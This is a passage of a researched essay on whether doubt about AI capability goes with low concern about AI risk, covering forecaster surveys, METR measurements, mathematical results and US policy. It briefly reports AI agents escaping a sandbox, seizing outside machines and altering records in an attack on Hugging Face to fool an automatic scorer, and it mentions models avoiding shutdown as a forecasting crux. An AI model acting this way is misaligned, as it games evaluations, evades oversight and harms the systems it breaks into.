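Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thought there was a 20% chance that progress had stalled. Suppose a disappointing launch is 90% likely if progress has stalled and 45% likely if it hasn't, since companies can botch a launch for other reasons. Seeing one such launch would then double the odds of a stall from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of about 33%. That is a real change, but far from proof. Several disappointing releases in a row, from different companies, would be much stronger evidence.

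By the spring of 2026, even Marcus was calling Claude Code the biggest advance since GPT-4, and OpenAI's models later proved new theorems. If Krishnan meant only that AGI wouldn't arrive in 2025, he was right. But this progress makes it hard to claim that anyone had disproved a somewhat longer forecast.

### What Washington had already decided

The Trump administration made its main decision on AI safety in January 2025, about seven months before GPT-5 launched, when Trump returned to office and cancelled President Biden's order on the subject. The launch may have made officials more comfortable with that policy, but it can't have caused it. Transformer predicted that policymakers would pick up on talk of a slowdown and feel less urgency about preparing for powerful AI. The worry was reasonable, but it isn't evidence that they did.

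Both advisers also had reasons that didn't depend on the models' limits. In a September 2025 interview reported in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), Krishnan defined winning the race as getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks equated calls for better safety infrastructure with abandoning the race for AI dominance. Someone who wanted the United States to win this race would presumably want it even more if AGI were close.

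(Krishnan had previously been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, according to the Revolving Door Project, and ran its London office from 2023, the year the Lords were taking evidence. It's not surprising that he shared the firm's outlook. That doesn't show that the firm shaped any particular policy.)

### Trump's "hoax" posts

On Monday 14 September 2026, Trump posted six times about AI on Truth Social. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic the week before. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei had called for AI development to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk had then joined him in urging more caution. Technology shares were falling.

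RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reported that Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said it was a hoax that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World". He compared the warnings to those about climate change. The same day, he phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference, and told him that the robots would not be taking over.

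This dismisses the risk outright, but Trump didn't argue that the technology was weak. In a post quoted by The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, he called AI and data centres the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History", bigger than oil or the internet. He may privately doubt that machines can outthink people, but the reasons he gave were about China, the AI companies and himself.

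He argued that limits on American AI would only help China, and cited Beijing's dismissal of Silicon Valley's warnings. If China won't slow down, the United States could indeed lose its lead by slowing down, but that doesn't change how dangerous AI is. Altman had asked for the government's help in working with other countries, which might reduce the disadvantage of slowing down.

Trump also found it suspicious that the leaders of an industry would ask for regulation that could bankrupt them. Vice President JD Vance called their requests "a bit weird", according to Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026). But people are normally more believable when they argue against their own interests. Trump's suspicion also conflicts with the one the Lords heard, that big companies want regulation because it protects them from competitors, since the same rule can't both ruin these companies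 and protect them.

He also argued that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The Indian Express' *‘A sick conspiracy’* (2026) reported him saying that his government had already stopped Anthropic from doing anything harmful. Like LeCun's confidence in engineers, this is a claim about control, and it makes sense only if AI needs controlling. Relying on a president also offers no protection after that president leaves office.

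Trump's critics point out that he has spent millions of dollars on shares in companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. That is a reason to distrust his judgement about AI, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is, and neither are the AI companies' motives.

### The task force and the guardrails

Trump's decisions that year were less dismissive than his posts. The Indian Express noted that he had introduced AI rules in June, three months before he called the danger a hoax. On 20 September, Drudge Retort's *Trump Vows to Form 'AI Force'* (2026) linked to a report that he had promised a new body to deal with AI while still calling fears of a superintelligence a hoax. He announced the body on 4 October as the "Super Intelligence Force". The Washington Examiner reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it.

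Setting up a task force doesn't restrict any company, but naming it after superintelligence suggests that the president doesn't regard superintelligence as science fiction.

Reuters reported that by early November Trump was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". It isn't clear why his tone softened. The attack on Hugging Face and the companies' warnings may have worried him, but he also faced midterm elections, and many voters disliked data centres and feared for their jobs. He was still concerned about falling behind China, and would be at least as concerned if he believed that superintelligence was a year away.

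## People whose views on capability and on risk come apart

In Washington, some people who doubted language models were also calm about the danger of AI. Elsewhere, people often hold one view without the other. Some of the people who most fear AI think language models are a dead end, and some forecasters who expect machines to beat people at nearly all mental work this century see very little danger of extinction.

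### Byrnes and the missing algorithm

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) defends a scenario that people worried about AI often discussed a decade or two ago. A small team builds an unimpressive system, which improves itself into a superintelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months. The system needs so little computing power that people called it a "brain in a box in a basement". Its goals are nothing like ours unless somebody makes a technical breakthrough first. Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI at the Astera Institute, says most safety researchers now find this scenario very unlikely or already disproved, but he still finds it closer to the truth than they do.

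He thinks language models get almost all their power from imitating text that people wrote. Imitation gives them useful abilities quickly, but it also naturally limits them to roughly what people already know. As an example of what is missing, he says no present AI could found a company by itself and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue.

Byrnes expects something better than language models because of the human brain. He regards the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out nearly blank. The brain's design has to be simple enough to fit in our genes, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this design went on to invent farming, science and computers. Byrnes concludes that there is a simple and very powerful way of learning that nobody has found yet. He thinks whoever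 finds it won't need years of engineering for each new job, because the system will learn jobs as people do. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run such a system at human level, and even train it.

The brain is proof that some physical system can learn this way, but not that anyone is about to discover how. One reader objected that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one, so people who doubt language models have no compelling reason to expect a better method within five or ten years. Another replied that a training run with as much computation as a brain performs in a lifetime now costs about $200,000, and might cost $30,000 in five years, so researchers will be able to try many more ideas. But that reader thought such reasons alone justified at most about a 25% chance within ten years.

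Byrnes also concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely arrive through a sudden breakthrough that somebody could have made years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. The chain reaction is a decent precedent for a sudden danger.

His claim that language models cannot go beyond human knowledge now looks wrong, since OpenAI's models have proved theorems that no human had proved. If language models can do so, he has to worry about them as well as about their successor.

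In some ways Byrnes's doubt about language models makes the problem look harder. Governments can watch a few enormous data centres but not every graphics card, and safety methods designed for language models may not work on a different kind of machine. In 1973 John McCarthy argued for waiting on similar grounds, since nobody could design controls for machines nobody understood. Byrnes has instead written a 15-part series on the safety of brain-like AGI, which he was still revising in June 2026.

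### Ruthenis's bear case

Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, pictures a language model's skills as scattered points, each one a problem whose solution was in the training data, along with its close neighbours. A model can therefore do one task brilliantly and fail at a very similar one, though any person who could do the first could do both. Long projects move further from those points, so coding agents go wrong once a program becomes complicated. Ruthenis expected larger models to keep getting better at predicting text without becoming much more intelligent in general, and training with rewards for correct answers to help mainly where a computer can check the answers.

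Marcus could have written most of the passage up to this point. But Ruthenis then predicts that somebody will find another approach, probably in the 2030s, perhaps through a small change to language models or a hybrid of the kind Marcus recommends. The passage ends with "By default, everyone will die in <1 year after that." In March 2025, Ruthenis roughly guessed that the missing insights would take 5 to 15 years.

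*A Bear Case* contains much more argument about the limits of language models than about those deaths. A later post that appears to be by the same writer, *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, refers readers to Byrnes for the argument that another method could produce superintelligence with far less data and computing power. Anyone who rejects that argument can accept everything Ruthenis says about language models and still expect a slower, safer transition.

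Ruthenis made one exception to the forecast. If language models "solved" mathematics, which Ruthenis did not expect, the other predictions might not hold. Alexander says an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved Navier–Stokes. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* treats mathematics as a less decisive test, arguing that a model could automate formal proofs by combining an enormous stock of known tricks and still be unable to come up with something like information theory. That may be right, but it makes the doubt about language models harder to test, especially as the writer admits to having no precise definition of innovation.

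The same post gives about an 80% chance that language models neither become AGI nor automate research on themselves. In that case, according to the post, AI could kill us only through a new paradigm, so doubts about language models do bring some relief. But the post also gives about a 5% chance to a stranger possibility, in which models that never become generally intelligent still learn to improve themselves. They might then defeat humanity through speed and numbers, using only skills learned from their training data.

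### How long until the next paradigm?

Byrnes and Ruthenis both rely on guesses about when the next method will arrive. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Alexander tried to calculate the timing. He was answering people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far away to worry about.

He used Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. To get exact odds from it, assume that today is a random moment in the gap between one great advance and the next. The share of the gap that is already over is then equally likely to be any fraction from 0 to 1. The gap lasts more than t further years only if that share is smaller than T/(T + t), so:

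> chance that the next advance takes more than t more years = T / (T + t)

The rule gives a 25% chance of an advance within a third of the time since the last one. Alexander dates the transformer, the network design behind language models, to 2017. Nine years had passed, so the chance of a comparable advance within three years is 25%. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, 16 years back, which gives a 25% chance of something equally important within a little over five years. Many people who expect language models themselves to become AGI think that will take about as long.

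Shifting these dates slightly makes little difference. If deep learning began in 2012, the five years become about four and a half. The choice of advance matters far more. If AGI needs only another idea the size of letting models reason before they answer, a 2024 landmark on Alexander's list, the chance reaches 25% in eight months. If it needs something as basic as the multi-layer perceptron, an early layered neural network that he dates to 1967, reaching 25% takes nearly 20 years. He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. This is a fair reply to LeCun, who wants to keep deep learning, and to Marcus, who wants to combine it with symbolic code, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the whole approach is wrong.

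The rule is also open to question because it is based only on how long people have already waited. Someone applying it in 1976, nine years after the perceptron on Alexander's list, would have expected an even chance of the next landmark by 1985. It came in 2010. The rule gave a wait that long about a 21% chance, so the example doesn't refute it, but it does show that an even chance by a given date leaves room for a much longer wait.

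Alexander considers the objection that the easy ideas have already been found. He replies that fields also gain researchers, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has gained them at an unprecedented rate. But the gaps on his list differ widely, with 43 years between the perceptron and deep learning and 7 between deep learning and the transformer. He could say that advances are accelerating because AI has gained researchers so quickly, but two gaps are too few to establish a trend.

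*4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* proposes a different rule, that theoretical breakthroughs are memoryless. The time people have already waited then has no effect on the time still to go. If the average wait is m years:

> chance of an advance within t years = 1 − e^(−t/m)

If the average wait for an advance is nine years, the memoryless rule gives a 28% chance of one within three years, which is close to Alexander's figure. If the average is 43 years, the chance is 7%. Nobody knows which average is right. After 20 years without an advance, Lindy's Law would put the chance for the next three years at 13%, while the memoryless rule with the nine-year average would still put it at 28%.

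The post then calls ten years "implausibly long" for the next paradigm, but that doesn't follow from its own rule. For an advance to be 90% likely within ten years, the average wait would have to be about four years, and by Alexander's dates, nine years had already passed since the transformer.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI is mostly ignorance of the underlying odds, and that a range often describes it better than a single percentage. It gives the example of a six-sided die on which you know that one side has a star and that three others might have one. The chance of rolling a star is then somewhere between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6. Any reasonable range for when the next paradigm will arrive would include both a few years and many decades.

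Even if the 25% figure is correct, it is the chance of an advance as big as the language model, not the chance of AGI. Neither deep learning nor the transformer was enough by itself, so one more advance of that size may not be enough either. Under the memoryless rule, with an average wait of nine years, the chance of at least one such advance within three years is 28%, and the chance of at least two is about 4%.

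A new idea also takes time to become a product. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander replies that companies spent most of that time scaling up, and that they now have the computers. The reply is persuasive if the new method can use the same computers.

He also thinks that AI companies won't risk money on new paradigms while language models keep improving, and that if progress stopped, they would spend a few months trying existing proposals. This makes the 25% harder to justify, because an advance is less likely to come soon if the richest companies aren't looking for it. Some people are looking, including LeCun's start-up. But one of Byrnes's readers pointed out that several rival network designs have matched the transformer without substantially beating it, so the existing proposals may not be much better.

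Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that one advance would be enough and a 50% chance that companies could exploit it in time. Alexander's 25% then falls to about 6%. That is still a high probability for an event that might be catastrophic, and he was only arguing against people who place AGI in a vague, distant future. As Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar*, the bar for taking such a risk seriously should be low. The calculation is too weak to predict when AGI will arrive, but a skeptic would need a much better one to show that it won't arrive soon.

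### Forecasters who expect powerful AI

LeCun expects human-level machines to come from something other than language models, and still sees almost no danger of extinction. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar combination of views in a group of forecasters. The researchers, mainly from the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about the danger and tried to find out why.

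The 11 skeptics had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament and had impressed the organisers or other contestants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, usually a year or two ahead. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Most were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by people in the effective altruism movement.

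For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs every fortnight. On these calls each had to summarise the other's view and help look for a "crux", an event by 2030 that would change somebody's mind. The typical skeptic put in 80 hours and the typical concerned participant 31. These were the median answers:

| Forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
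| AI beats people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (start of study) | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (end of study) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| World economy grows over 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

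Both groups strongly expected powerful AI, and the skeptics were slightly more confident of it. Dividing each group's final median for risk by its final median for powerful AI gives a rough idea of how dangerous the group thought such AI would be. The result is about 0.13% for the skeptics (0.12% divided by 90%) and about 23% for the concerned group (20% divided by 88%). The groups therefore disagreed almost entirely about what happens after people build powerful AI.

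However, skeptics still had doubts about higher levels of capability. Many thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as happened with driverless cars, and that robots would lag behind software. Some expected AI to run short of useful training data. The median skeptic also saw a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely. These views help to explain the 405 years between the two dates in the last row. Rosenberg and colleagues list four main disagreements, of which only the first is about feasibility: how long AI will take to far exceed people in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

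The definition of catastrophe also lowers the skeptics' estimate. It covers extinction, or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. Billions of people living permanently under machine rule would not count. When the researchers asked about a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and widespread misery, the skeptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. The skeptics put the chance of such a disaster before 2100 at only 7.6%, compared with 35% for the concerned group.

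A low forecast also didn't mean that someone dismissed the risk. One skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die called for the same government response as a 25% chance. Some of these people would object to being called skeptics about AI risk.

### What moved the forecasters

Hardly anyone changed their views much. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation. Such stubbornness isn't unique to debates about AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked on joint projects with their opponents reported that beliefs had changed, while 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

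Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The reaction to an impressive new model had thus slightly reduced some participants' concern about AI risk.

Most kinds of technical progress would not have changed the skeptics' minds much either. One of them thought it 75% likely that by 2030 a robot would be able to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. This skeptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would have stayed at 1.1% whether or not that happened.

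The best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The median skeptic thought this only 1% likely, but would have raised their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant thought it 25% likely. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant, mostly because the concerned participant would be slightly less worried if no group reached that conclusion.

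The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had some of these features, since the agents escaped a sandbox, took control of outside machines and altered records. The attack doesn't settle the question by itself, because METR or a similar group would have to conclude that models have all three abilities.

Superforecasters in the earlier tournament expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030. By February 2026, LeCun was already taking it for granted that machines win Olympiads. The superforecasters badly underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics, and the experts underestimated it by less. That is a reason to give less weight to the skeptics' long timelines, though it doesn't show who is right about what powerful machines will do.

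### Field's survey of 111 experts

The researchers had chosen their small group of forecasters because its members disagreed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed a broader group of 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students about both capability and risk. It defined AGI as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists.

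Only 27% of the experts agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The other 73% did not agree about existing paradigms, though some of them were undecided. If everyone answered both questions, at least 50% of the experts were unconvinced that present methods lead to AGI but still thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

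On another question, some 42% of respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. By the same arithmetic, at least 19% both agreed with this and wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophe. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, or they may not have noticed the tension.

Field also let people describe the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk in their own words. One wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another said the misconception was that anyone warning of catastrophe is talking only about language models.

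People who thought the risks were overstated also tended to think that future AI would be a tool without goals of its own, and that we could always switch it off. These were the strongest correlations Field found, and they had little to do with present methods. Field calls this pair of beliefs the view of AI as a controllable tool, and contrasts it with the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent.

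Across the professions in Field's survey, doubt about current AI methods does go with lower concern about risk. Safety researchers averaged 3.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that existing paradigms can produce AGI, while academics averaged 2.40. On whether people overstate catastrophic risks, the averages were 1.57 and 3.27. But only about ten safety researchers took part, most from a single fellowship, and people who expect AGI soon have an obvious reason to go into AI safety. Just 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and those who care about the subject were probably more likely to reply.

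### Causes of low concern

Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The evidence is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, Russell's point about resources and shutdown, had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The forecasting skeptics also spent weeks studying the arguments without becoming much more worried.

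Experiments are better than correlations at showing cause. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of AI in the near future, and another was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the differences between the texts were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. A text like Aschenbrenner's is also frightening, so it changes more than a reader's view of timing.

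Published estimates of the chance of catastrophe, often called p(doom), are even less helpful. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits this number into four component probabilities and chooses values that match the totals given by well-known experts. The paper describes these values as rough guesses, only vaguely linked to what the experts say. Many other combinations would give the same totals. Someone who puts the chance at 1% might doubt that anyone will build AI capable of causing a catastrophe, or might expect it next year and trust its engineers to make it safe.

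People's stated reasons are more informative, but they may not be the real ones. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the skeptics they studied generally assumed that the world changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Each group also said it would learn more if people on its own side changed their minds than if people on the other side did. The median skeptic would not have changed their estimate of the risk at all if several leading alignment researchers had halved theirs. Habits of thought like these could produce both doubt about capability and low concern about danger, without either causing the other.

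The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* raises the possibility that the two groups differ in personality, though nobody in the study took a personality test. The skeptics met more deadlines and spent more time on each question, so they may be more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences.

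Like Michie's 1973 poll, these surveys show which views people held at one moment. They prove that neither view requires the other, but to find out how often doubt about capability causes low concern, researchers would have to follow the same people as their expectations about AI changed. Most of the forecasters' questions will have answers by 2030, and researchers could then survey the same 22 people again.

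## How rapid progress changed the doubters' arguments

Nobody seems to have surveyed the same skeptics every year since ChatGPT came out. But many people published their doubts about AI, then wrote about their views again after the models had improved. Their statements show which doubts they gave up and whether they became more worried as a result.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes half the time. METR gives models software tasks of many different lengths, records which ones they complete and fits a curve to the results:

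> chance of success = 1 / (1 + (length of task / time horizon)^b)

The number b controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, for example, a model with a 12-hour time horizon has an 80% chance of completing a three-hour task, but a 99% chance only on tasks of about seven minutes or less. A model can therefore have a long time horizon and still be as unreliable as Marcus says.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's time horizon estimates. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a time horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. Live Science's *AI can handle tasks twice as complex every few months* reported METR's original finding that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years.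 The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, puts the doubling time since 2024 at three to four months. Doubling every four months multiplies the time horizon by 8 in a year, compared with about 3 when it doubles every seven months.

The recent estimates are very rough. METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Lee warned that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure with much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the exponential trend continued for some abilities.

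Even people who follow these figures closely have guessed too low. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, she called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

This growth is strong evidence against the idea that accumulating errors would keep language models from doing long tasks. But nearly all the tasks used to measure it were self-contained and had results a computer could check, unlike much of people's work.

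### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave an AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025.

One surprise doesn't discredit a forecaster, since about one in 43 events with a 2.3% chance should happen. But a forecaster who had said 23% gave ten times as much probability to what happened, and should gain credibility relative to the first by the same factor. Williams concludes that the record on capabilities seems to favour the people he affectionately calls crazy over many of their critics.

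People had also overestimated what an Olympiad gold medal would mean. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, whether a machine that could win one wouldn't simply be AGI. Sanderson expected the medal to be another benchmark that AI would pass without any sudden transformation. Patel said in a later interview, *Grant Sanderson*, that this prediction was correct.

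Progress in mathematics then sped up. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, according to Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*.

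Mathematicians had looked for this proof for more than 160 years, so Claude can't have copied it from its training data. That makes it very hard to maintain that language models only rearrange what people have already written. One can still doubt that they can choose what to work on. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Both may be right, but Patel's reply matters more for judging danger, because a machine can do a lot of damage while working on a problem that somebody else chose.

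### Unfamiliar games and paid work

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to test whether AI can cope with something new. Players get a series of small games without instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. At its launch in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

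ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. This gives Marcus some support, since changing the software around the model raised its score by about 30 points. But the scores weaken his older claim that neural networks break down when a problem isn't close to their training examples. Developers may have trained their models on similar games, though, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle unfamiliar problems.

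The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had already paid professionals to do, and counted how often the agent's result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

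Until recently, a skeptic could say that models passed exams but were nearly useless for paid work. That is no longer true, although even the best models have still fallen short on most projects. Freelance projects also come with a written brief, while an employee spends months learning what the boss likes and which mistakes to avoid. Patel has argued for a year and a half that models lack the basic ability to learn this way. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he pointed out that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

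### Doubts based on real research work

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, bases his skepticism on what AI does inside AI companies. He calculates that models succeed at real tasks 80% of the time only when the task would take a person about 9 minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, or roughly six and nine hours. He says the gap is growing.

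OpenAI's own figures look both worse and better than this suggests. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimated that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. At March's 23% success rate on the shorter tasks, the length of task agents could manage therefore more than doubled in seven months. Naam could still be right that agents are improving much more slowly at doing short jobs reliably, which matters more to anyone who wants to leave them unsupervised.

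Models do worst when the work requires judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reported. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI can replace researchers now, but weaker reasons to think it isn't dangerous. Developers can train models most effectively on tasks with a clear test of success, such as breaking into a computer, where the attacker either gets in or doesn't. An AI that is much better at such tasks than at running a research programme may be less useful to researchers but more capable of dangerous cyberattacks.

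### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio changed their minds early. Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He was alarmed partly because he now expected human-level machines much sooner, and partly because computers can pool knowledge in a way brains can't. He told the BBC that thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and then share all of it by copying their weights, as if 10,000 people automatically knew whatever any one of them had learned.

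That July, Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that ChatGPT had surprised him. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might take a few years or a few decades. The possibility of a few years particularly worried him because it would leave too little time to prepare.

Arguments about machines that seek power were already many years old when some doubters became alarmed. New models explain the timing of their alarm much better than new arguments do, so their earlier calm probably came at least partly from thinking such machines were far away. Selman described the same change after the 2009 panel. LeCun saw the same models but stayed calm, because his confidence came mainly from believing that engineers could keep control.

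Hinton has since become more alarmed. Common Dreams reported in November 2026 that he puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20% and thinks Congress has "maybe a year" left to act.

### The METR report on Anthropic

Most of the changes of mind in November 2026 came after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build the next one faster.

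METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before October 2025, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* noted that people remained in control of the research and used AI mainly as an assistant. Staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If research depended only on staff output, a twelvefold gain for everyone would have made progress 12 times as fast. Either the staff overestimated the model's help, or something else, such as waiting for experiments to finish, limited progress.

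Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that increases in spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. They may be partly right even though computing power didn't grow faster, because companies also spend on people and data.

METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so their finding of one is less likely to be the result of confirmation bias.

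Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", said the report had moved his median date for an AI that can outperform the best human AI researchers from about 2030 to 2027. Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of an AI that can outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027 at a little under 50%, and asks why anyone needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months.

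### Why Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He still thinks models are worse than people at almost everything, but he no longer thinks this will slow them down for long.

Patel's argument starts with mathematics, where AI improved fastest because a computer can check the answers. A computer can also check many results in AI research. A researcher who changes how a model learns can measure its error on text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters a new video game. A model could therefore become superb at AI research while remaining bad at most other jobs. But its discoveries would have general uses, like the transformer, which researchers invented for translation. Patel expects such a model to make as much progress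 in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and soon to produce a model that can learn any job.

One reader, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work of building AGI is deciding what to measure and how to measure it so that a model can't cheat. Patel replied with more examples of good measures, such as how quickly an AI trained on nothing written after 1700 could discover general relativity.

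Wu's objection is serious. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how to fool an automatic scorer, so the problem she describes has already occurred. The models METR tested also could not design a useful evaluation, which AI would have to do for Patel's argument to hold if people stopped choosing the measures. But people can keep choosing them, and AI might still greatly speed up the rest of the work.

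The Canadian mathematician Jacob Tsimerman responded to the same progress by joining OpenAI's safety team, a move he announced in July 2026, just after receiving a Fields Medal. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he said that he was confident AI would very shortly be much better than people at what professional mathematicians do, and that he was trying to direct others into AI safety. Many of the other mathematicians interviewed were optimistic about AI's effect on their work, at least in the near future.

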